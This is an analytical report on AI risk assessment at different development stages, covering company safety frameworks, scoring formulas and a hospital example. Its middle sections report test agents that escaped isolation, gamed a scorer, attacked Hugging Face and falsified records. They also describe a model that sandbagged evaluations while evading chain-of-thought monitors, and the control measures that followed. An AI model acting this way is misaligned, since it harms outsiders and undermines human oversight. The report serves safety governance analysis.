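Murphy and Matthews propose asking narrower questions, based on 64 factors that an assessor can observe or document. For example, the assessor checks whether anyone has tested for bias, whether the application is new and how many bias incidents there have been, instead of guessing how likely one is. This sounds sensible, but they present no experiment showing that it produces better ratings.

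Some developers already use outside testers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes work over the previous year with ten firms that test AI systems generally, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. Google, xAI and Microsoft have also agreed to let US and British government bodies test their models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. These testers have much less reason than the product team to defend an earlier rating.

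### Tests that take longer than the release cycle

Better assessors can't help if the evidence arrives too late. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, described this problem in February when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But passing the tests doesn't prove that the risk is high, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

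Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory (a "wet lab"), which should give more direct evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Results from an older model can still be useful, depending on what they showed. If the older model gave people dangerous help, the newer and more capable one probably would too, but a finding that the older model was harmless is much weaker evidence about its successor.

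While a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, it can act as if the model has. Anthropic says it has done this whenever it faced that uncertainty. In May 2025 it activated a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for the relevant models. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. In this case, the assessment changed the terms of a release but didn't prevent it.

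This kind of precaution is practical only while a company can add the safeguards at reasonable cost. Anthropic could do so with ASL-3, but it warns that a single company might find it impossible to implement the safeguards for even more capable models. The company would then have to either wait for the slow test or release the model without knowing the result.

The hospital has a milder version of this problem. It has to wait six months to learn whether clinicians still read drafts carefully after that long, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The hospital could launch anyway and have a pharmacist check every dose until the study is finished. This would be a reasonable use of a few months of a pharmacist's time, because the hospital wouldn't have to guess whether clinicians were still reading carefully.

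### The power to stop a launch

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody really wants to be told not to deploy at this stage, because the organisation has spent most of the money and may have announced a launch date. Murphy and Matthews point out that teams have an incentive to describe risks as manageable, because a high rating can delay deployment or require more spending on controls.

Part of this reluctance is reasonable. Suppose the hospital has spent £2 million on a system that will save it £1 million and needs another £300,000 to finish. The hospital should finish the system, even though it should never have started, because spending another £300,000 will save £1 million. A well-run organisation will therefore sometimes complete projects that it would have rejected at the feasibility stage. But the £2 million already spent should not change how much danger to patients the board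 will accept. If the board judged a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful letter too high in January, it should reject the same chance in December.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI published a draft safety framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI also released the model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude Opus 4. These examples don't prove that a launch date caused the change, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can remove it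 after a model has crossed it.

The most detailed evidence on how firm these checkpoints are comes from the evaluation in which NVIDIA scored 16%. Stelling and colleagues first published it for SaferAI in December 2025. Its criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One of two researchers gave each initial score, two more reviewed them all, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

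The best score, 34%, was Anthropic's. OpenAI was one point behind, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, three times the median, so the low marks don't simply reflect an impossible standard. The scores that bear most directly on a readiness assessment are these:

| What the framework should contain | Result |
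|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether to proceed | Ten of twelve companies scored 50% or more |
| A policy to halt if safeguards are inadequate | Four companies scored 50%, the rest 25% or less |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Eight companies scored 0% |
| Internal audit of risk management | Seven companies scored 0% |

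The companies are fairly good at writing down how they will make the decision, but much worse at committing to stop. The lack of measurable targets is probably the most serious weakness. If a framework calls for "sufficient" safeguards without setting a number, such as the share of attacks that may succeed, someone has to decide what is sufficient just before the launch, when the pressure is greatest. Several companies also judge their risk relative to competitors, so one company can use another's lower standard to excuse its own.

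The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that breaks detailed promises would outscore a careful one with a short document. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The scores don't reflect the changes Anthropic made in February 2026.

In that revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors do, and explained why. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, concluded that it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is a fair point about honesty, but dropping the commitment still weakens the checkpoint. GovAI also noted that the new public reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

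The law may make these commitments firmer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), many of the measures in company frameworks are voluntary, and companies have not consistently kept earlier voluntary commitments. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. But the threat of a fine could also lead companies to make vaguer commitments, because a company that promises to stop at a specific test result is much more likely to be fined than one that promises to take "appropriate" action.

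The hospital's board can protect itself more simply by setting the conditions for launch before anyone has seen the test results. It might decide that the AI will not be used for discharge letters if clinicians miss more than one planted error in twenty. In the test described earlier they missed six in forty, three times the limit, so the launch would be delayed. The board could still change the rule, but it would have to do so openly, after the result was known. The hospital has kept its old letter templates in working order, so it could use them during the delay.

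## Risk during testing and internal use, before any release

A checkpoint just before release is early enough only if little can go wrong before then. This is a fair assumption for many systems. The hospital can test its letter system on invented patients, with no connection to the post room, so a wrong dose in a test letter harms nobody. But once staff rely on the drafts during the month of internal use, a nurse could give a wrong dose before any patient has received a letter. The hospital should therefore finish its readiness assessment before internal use begins.

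Some systems can do harm while engineers are still testing them. An agent that can run programs and reach a network may affect people who have nothing to do with the test. Testers also remove some safeguards on purpose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on catastrophic risks, they measure dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can do, but the test environment then has to contain it. If it doesn't, the residual risk is close to the inherent risk, which is the risk with no safeguards in place.

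AI developers already accept part of this argument. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, compared their policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready.

### The attack on Hugging Face

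In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It gave tasks from the ExploitGym benchmark to tens of thousands of agents running on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. On 11 July, some of them began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

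Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they could produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never built that check, so submitting the answers would have been enough. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

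OpenAI was not watching closely enough to stop them. It mostly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

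OpenAI retested its safeguards and concluded that those in its public products at the time would have prevented the attack (*Path to Astra*, 2026). If that is right, the agents were more dangerous in the laboratory than they would have been in a released product. A checkpoint at release relies on the opposite assumption. OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, but its conclusion is plausible because it had built them for customers and left them out of the test.

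METR's figures are estimates because its researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read the many long records, and a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own records on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI published its findings on the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that some matters remained undisclosed. These limits do not affect the main point, because OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

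Moving the readiness assessment from release to internal use would not fully solve the problem, because capability tests like ExploitGym supply the evidence for that assessment and so have to happen first. A test this dangerous needs its own assessment of what the agents can reach, who is watching them and how quickly someone can stop them.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's framework does require safeguards before release for some models. It has two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. For cybersecurity they work like this:

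| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model significantly increases existing dangers | The model creates a new kind of danger with no precedent |
| Cybersecurity example | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help |
| When safeguards against severe harm are due | Before deployment | During development too, even if OpenAI never plans to deploy the model |
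| If the safeguards aren't ready | OpenAI may not deploy the model | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard |

A model rated High can evidently cause harm during development. GPT-5.6 Sol had that rating, and agents running on it could still help attack another company. The distinction between High and Critical models would make sense if High models were dangerous mainly when used by malicious customers, and only Critical models were dangerous wherever they ran.

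The framework deals with "severe" harms, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack on Hugging Face was far below that threshold. An organisation can follow such a framework perfectly and still expose outsiders to smaller harms, so it also needs an ordinary risk assessment.

Before release, the High threshold also requires OpenAI to secure the model during development. In cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, before any "large-scale internal deployment". Tens of thousands of agents is certainly large-scale, but it is less clear whether a test counts as a deployment, and therefore whether the rule applied in July.

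OpenAI had already faced a dispute over this rule. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with a High rating, without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A company has an interest in the narrower reading when a launch or a large test depends on it, so it should settle such questions in advance.

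OpenAI needs to test a model to find out whether it has reached the Critical threshold, and by then the model is already running. The framework partly deals with this by extending its extra safeguards to models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, but that works only if the forecast is accurate.

### What OpenAI paused

The forecast for Astra, OpenAI's next model, came late. On 7 August the company announced that test results from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, meant it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now had two reasons to slow down, and on 18 August it explained what it had done, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

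- Immediately after the attack, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for deployment.
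- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.
- It paused work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. A significant amount was still paused on 18 August.

The large run resumed on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

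It is debatable whether this was the halt the framework describes. Some Astra training continued under the new controls, which is consistent with the framework if those controls met the Critical standard. But OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance, and did both while preparing a launch. Its published test results are encouraging. In a simulation based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known problem, but OpenAI designed the simulation after the attack, when it already knew what to look for.

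OpenAI had expected to update its framework before it had any Critical model. Instead, it announced on 18 August that it needed an approach beyond the existing framework, and it released Astra about two weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates from 2023. The April 2025 version still appears to be current, so OpenAI seems to have released its first Critical model under rules it had already called too narrow.

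OpenAI has published parts of a replacement. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

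卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the process should work. A second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. This is a real checkpoint long before release, although all the reviewers work for OpenAI. The dissenting report is also a good defence against the anchoring described earlier, because its writer's job is to disagree.

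OpenAI paused training again that month. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported on 29 September that the pause affected the company's latest model and came as reports of unexpected behaviour by agents increased. The article did not give the length of the pause.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The priority during research is containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

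The order may take much longer than 35 seconds to arrive. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. An hour is far shorter than the days the July agents had, but a large group of agents can do a lot in that time. The automatic stop is probably the more valuable change because it doesn't depend on anyone making a quick decision.

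### Internal use

Once a model passes its early tests, the developer's staff usually start using it. This internal use can last weeks or months before release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

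A developer needs time to test a model and correct its faults, so six weeks of internal use is not evidence of carelessness. But during that time, staff can give the model real work on company systems while people outside know little about it. An employee could also misuse the model, and safeguards designed to stop malicious customers may not stop an insider.

Three sets of rules now address this period: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that all three expect frontier developers to do two things:

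- make a plan for managing the risks of internal use, and carry it out
- write reports on those risks, describing the safeguards and the residual risk

The guide proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. A developer would write one whenever it began to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that the model was safe to use. Details about threats from employees would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

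This would be a useful record, and writing the argument down may expose its weaknesses. But a duty to report does not by itself make staff wait for a review before using a model. If they can start before anyone has read the report, it may come too late to affect their decision. Regulators would also be relying on the developer's description of its own safeguards, though the company could reduce this problem by giving outsiders access. In November OpenAI announced that four organisations, including METR, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

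OpenAI has also added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra. In another statement that month, OpenAI said the evaluation was required before "broader" internal deployment, which suggests that a smaller group may use the model first. That would be reasonable if the group were small and closely monitored.

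Astra made some evaluation evidence harder to trust. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI stresses that it mostly saw this when it had told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, a future model that hid its abilities without being told to could pass the checkpoint and enter internal use with a rating that was too low.

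### Assessing before the training run

The earliest useful time to assess risk would be before the final training run. By then the developer has chosen the model's design and data, but has not yet used most of the computing power or created the model that could cause harm.

Developers have good reasons to assess risk at this point. Modern agents learn partly by using tools, so a badly contained agent can act on the outside world during training. A developer also has to protect a dangerous model from theft as soon as it exists, and strong security takes time to build. It can prepare during the months of planning, when a delay costs much less than stopping a half-finished run. The people who decide are also not yet under pressure from a launch date.

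OpenAI, for example, held back its large run, trained and evaluated at a smaller scale, checked its safeguards, and then restarted the large run. In effect, the smaller runs provided evidence for a preliminary assessment of the larger one.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. OpenAI underestimated one model before July, and in August only a few days of test results changed its view of Astra. OpenAI's framework treats even a careful test of a finished model as a lower bound on what people may later get from it, so a forecast made before training must be less certain still. Developers will delay many harmless models if they set the threshold for concern low, and miss some dangerous ones if they set it high.

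One response is to test repeatedly during the training run, as Microsoft does with its screening. In the original 2023 draft of its framework, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. A run that ended with eight times the computing power of the last tested model would have included tests at two, four and eight times that amount. Under the looser 2025 version, if OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk, it chooses a suitable point during development for testing. Fixed intervals seem better for a risk that is hard to forecast, because the tests take place even when nobody expects to find anything.

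Unpredictable capabilities are also a weaker objection to assessing containment than to assessing the model. Engineers may not know how skilled an agent will become, but they can know before training which networks it will be able to reach and who will monitor it. OpenAI could have found the gaps in its monitoring before July without predicting anything about its models.

The other objection is cost. OpenAI reports that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. That is expensive, but it is a smaller share of the company's total computing power, which is also used for unmonitored work.

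Delays also affect safety research, because researchers need access to advanced models to learn how they misbehave and test ways of correcting them. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, which shows that the pause had interrupted some of this work and that the company could limit the disruption. Any organisation that adds an early checkpoint should probably also prioritise safety work. Otherwise, it could delay research that would make the next model safer while less careful competitors carry on.

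Competition makes all these drawbacks harder to accept. Astra's quick release suggests that OpenAI could pause for a few weeks without falling behind, but a company that waited much longer might not keep up. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers accept common thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) says the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to start after July, but the proposal doesn't yet specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

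## Why the same project is rated differently at different stages

In August 2026, OpenAI changed its view of Astra after a few days of test results. Some of the model's training was unfinished, so Astra may have become more dangerous, or OpenAI may have learned how dangerous it already was. These explanations call for different responses, but someone who sees only the new rating can't tell which is right.

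A rating can change for four reasons:

| What changed | Example at the hospital | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The model now writes some of the doses | Test the changed part and check who has to approve it |
| Its surroundings | A ward loses two doctors, and the others read drafts faster | Repair or replace the safeguard that depended on them |
| The assessors' knowledge | A test shows that clinicians miss more wrong doses than anyone assumed | Correct the old rating and recheck other projects that relied on the same assumption |
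| The yardstick | The board redefines "high risk" | Rate the old projects again on the new scale |

A project's rating can change because assessors know more, because the scale is new, or because the system or its surroundings have changed, and several of these often happen at once. To separate them, assessors can re-rate the design they first approved, using current knowledge and the current scale. Suppose the preliminary rating was low and the readiness rating is high. If the original design would now be rated moderate, then better knowledge or a new scale explains the rise from low to moderate, and a change in the system or its surroundings explains the rise from moderate to high.

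### More freedom for the same model

The easiest changes to miss are those that leave the model alone. The hospital could keep the same model for years while its software staff gradually let it do more without asking. NVIDIA's category table, which put the letter system in category 3, gives these results as the system's autonomy grows:

| What the system does | Autonomy score | Category | Approval needed |
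|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a draft when a clinician asks for one | 1 | 3 | None |
| Decides which records to consult before drafting | 3 | 3 | None |
| Works through the day's letters by itself, then waits for a clinician to approve them | 4 | 4 | Business unit leader |
| Sends letters without anyone's approval | 5 | 5 | Independent committee |

Simkin and colleagues say the extra oversight should be in place before the new version is released, so the hospital couldn't switch on automatic sending in March and then wait until April to go to the committee.

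In the second row, the system picks its own records, so it can pick the wrong patient's. This is a new way to cause harm, but the category stays the same because healthcare already scores 3 and only the highest score counts. The hospital would need another rule to catch this change, such as retesting whenever the model gains access to new data.

The border between categories 4 and 5 is also unclear. If letters go out automatically while a clinician watches on a screen and can stop any of them, the clinician is overseeing the agent but not approving the letters. Category 5 seems the safer choice, because letters would still go out when the clinician looked away.

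Even if the hospital sent only the appointment notices automatically, the highest-score rule would put the whole project in category 5. The hospital could fairly split the project into two systems, as long as the software prevented the automatic one from sending discharge letters.

### Changes outside the system

A system can become riskier even if nobody changes it. Stelling and colleagues point out that attackers may find new methods or better tools, so a developer may need to update its safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same. For example, if criminals learned to hide instructions in scanned documents, the hospital's system could suddenly become unsafe. Retesting the model on last year's cases wouldn't reveal the problem. The hospital would need to follow news of such attacks and filter the documents.

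Competitors' releases can also change a project's rating. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. If a rival releases a model that can help people carry out cyberattacks, a second, similar model adds less danger than it would have added alone. Its rating on this relative measure therefore falls, even though the public is in more danger than before the rival's release.

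The relative measure is useful for deciding whether holding back one model would achieve much, but it's misleading as a description of how dangerous that model is. A company that uses it should also publish the absolute rating, so that readers can see when the relative rating has improved only because someone else has behaved worse.

### Learning more about the same system

Bayes' rule shows how a test should change a rating when the system stays the same. Suppose the hospital's assessors estimate from similar projects that there is a 20% chance the letter system has a serious flaw. Their test detects the flaw in 80% of systems that have it (the hit rate) and wrongly reports it in 10% of systems that don't (the false-alarm rate).

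If the system fails the test, the chance of a flaw is:

**(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 67%**

If it passes, the chance is:

**(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 5%**

Of 1,000 such systems, 200 would have the flaw, and 160 of those would fail the test while 40 would pass. Of the 800 without the flaw, 80 would fail and 720 would pass. So 160 of the 240 systems that fail would have the flaw, as would 40 of the 760 that pass.

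The assessors' estimate could therefore rise from 20% to 67% or fall to 5% without any change to the letter system. A low rating after a pass doesn't mean anyone has made the system safer.

How much a pass lowers the chance of a flaw depends on the test's hit rate. If the test detected 40% of flaws, a pass would lower the chance only to about 14%. For AI systems, the hit rate is often the least certain number in the calculation, which is a good reason to measure it by planting known errors, as the hospital did with its 40 wrong doses.

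Managers can also use this calculation to check their assessors. Weighted by the chances of a fail (24%) and a pass (76%), the two later estimates average 20%, the same as the first estimate. Testing alone should therefore not lower ratings on average. If an organisation's ratings nearly always fall between the preliminary and readiness assessments, and nobody has improved the projects in between, then either the first ratings are too high or the second ones are too low.

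Anthropic has published a correction of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make a biological weapon didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging, so the company couldn't find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

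Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk "very low" without considering these platforms. In August, after the gap had closed, the company retroactively raised the February rating to "low". The rating therefore rose after this part of the danger had fallen, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the system had become more dangerous.

Anthropic used a Claude model to search the transcripts, and its staff then read 62 flagged conversations that had no innocent explanation on record, along with a sample of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that it probably had more undiscovered problems of this kind than it had thought. That conclusion is right, because closing one gap doesn't correct the habit of leaving whole platforms out of an assessment.

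The same August report raised another rating, for misalignment in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and The Next Web concluded that the change reflected uncertainty and not new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp, because incidents in which models behave unexpectedly are evidence about how often developers' reassuring arguments are wrong. A developer can reasonably trust its own argument a little less after seeing them.

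### When the yardstick moves

METR measures AI models by their "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In January 2026 it expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was about 59 times as long as GPT-4's on the new tasks, up from about 16 times on the old ones.

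METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random noise between runs, and the new estimates generally fell within its wide margins of error. The statistical method can also change a score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

The remedy is to retest the old systems with the new method, but this isn't always possible. METR had earlier estimates for 33 models and updated fewer than half of them, partly because some models were no longer publicly available. The hospital should keep its old test letters and a record of every output, so that it can at least rescore the outputs if the developer withdraws the model.

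A change of wording is harder to notice than a change of tasks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may be justified, since a threshold that every new model crosses can't distinguish the dangerous ones. But Anthropic should still state how its current models would rate under the old wording.

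Stelling and colleagues found a more subtle example at Google DeepMind. One of its thresholds used to cover AI that substantially speeds up AI research compared with 2020–2024 rates. The revised version refers only to "historical rates". If AI makes research faster every year, the historical rate rises, and a model that would have crossed the old threshold might not cross the new one.

Sometimes only the limit on acceptable risk changes. After a widely reported accident at another hospital, the board might reject a risk it accepted last year. The board should then lower the limit openly and keep the rating the same. If it instead raises the rating from "moderate" to "high", staff may waste time looking for a change in the system.

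AI risk assessments also depend on how an organisation defines risk, as *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) observes. NIST's definition uses probability and magnitude. NVIDIA adds how easily people can detect and predict a hazard, so it gives a hazard that is hard to spot a higher rating even when the expected harm is the same.

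### NVIDIA's hazard score

NVIDIA uses this broader definition in its detailed risk assessment, which comes after the preliminary category. Assessors score each hazard with a formula:

**risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)**

The result runs from 1 to 64. Consider the hazard that a letter gives a patient the wrong dose. An assessor might score it like this, before and after the software staff let the model write doses from scanned notes:

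| Factor | Possible scores | At design | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 | 1: the software copies every dose | 2: the model writes a tenth of the doses |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 | 2: the harm could be permanent | 2: no change |
| Speed of onset | Gradual 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 | 1: harm could follow within days | 1: no change |
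| Detectability | Easy 0.5, hard 1, latent fault 2 | 0.5: clinicians should notice | 1: they missed 6 of 40 planted errors |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 | 2: an error could be in any letter | 0.5: most of the danger is in letters based on scanned notes |

At the design stage, the score is 1 × (2 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 7.5. Before deployment, it is 2 × (2 + 1) × (1 + 0.5) = 9.

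Three of the five factors have changed, although the overall score rose only slightly. The frequency rose because the system changed, and the detectability score rose because the assessors learned more about the clinicians. These two changes would have taken the score to 18, but the better predictability score halved it. Knowing which letters are dangerous is useful, but it doesn't protect patients until the hospital acts on it, for example by having a pharmacist check every letter based on scanned notes. This formula lowers the score before the hospital has taken any such step.

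The frequency scale has no units. If one letter in a thousand contains a wrong dose, the frequency per letter is low. But 50,000 letters a year would contain about 50 wrong doses, so an assessor considering the whole year could reasonably choose "high", which would raise the final score from 9 to 18.

The most serious flaw is that the formula doesn't measure the size of the harm. Simkin and colleagues define "severity" as duration plus speed of onset, but neither measures how badly people will suffer or how many will be harmed. If the software erased a patient's preference for large print, the severity would be 4, because the loss would be permanent and instantaneous. The wrong dose, which could kill the patient, has a severity of 3.

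The sample calculation in NVIDIA's own template is also wrong. It gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49 before safeguards and 5 after them, but the published table can't produce 49. Each bracket can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, and multiplying two of these by a frequency from 1 to 4 gives 36 possible scores:

1, 1.5, 2, 2.25, 2.5, 3, 3.75, 4, 4.5, 5, 6, 6.25, 6.75, 7.5, 8, 9, 10, 11.25, 12, 12.5, 13.5, 15, 16, 18, 18.75, 20, 22.5, 24, 25, 27, 30, 32, 36, 40, 48 and 64.

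A shorter proof is that 49 is 7 × 7, and no combination of the scores in the table introduces a factor of 7.

Perhaps 49 is a misprint for 48; apparently nobody checked the template against the table. The template lists three safeguards: blocking toxic prompts, which reduces likelihood; limiting how often people can use the model, which slows the onset; and a hidden watermark, which makes the output easier to detect. Even if all three worked well, the score could fall from 48 to 5 only if the frequency dropped from the highest level to the lowest, which is a lot to expect from a prompt filter. Stelling and colleagues complain that NVIDIA explains neither the drop nor why a score of 5 would be acceptable. This is only a template, so NVIDIA's real assessments may be more careful.

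### Multiplying ranks

Like many risk scores, the formula has a more general problem. Its frequency levels are ordinal, so they rank hazards but don't measure the distance between them. "High" is more frequent than "very low", but there's no reason to think it is exactly four times as frequent.

Multiplying scores can make the ranking of hazards depend on numbers that someone chose for convenience. Take two hazards whose detectability and predictability add up to 1. One has a medium frequency and is transient and gradual, so it scores 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The other has a very low frequency but is permanent and instantaneous, so it scores 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 and ranks higher. If the frequency levels are numbered 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 instead, they stay in the same order, but the ranking reverses because the first hazard now scores 100 and the second still scores 4. The Alan Turing Institute's method partly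 avoids this problem by treating its scales as roughly logarithmic and adding them, though it still has to assume that the steps are about the right size.

The best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), concerns grids like the US military's. It shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller risk. Cox also claims that a matrix can do worse than chance when the more severe hazards are rarer.

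*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) shows how a risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. In one example, a matrix rates a hazard low if its frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Values above 0.5 count as high, and frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 therefore has a frequency of 0.35. It is rated low, and its actual risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.1 has a frequency of 0.65, so it is rated medium, but its actual risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has a smaller actual risk than every hazard rated low.

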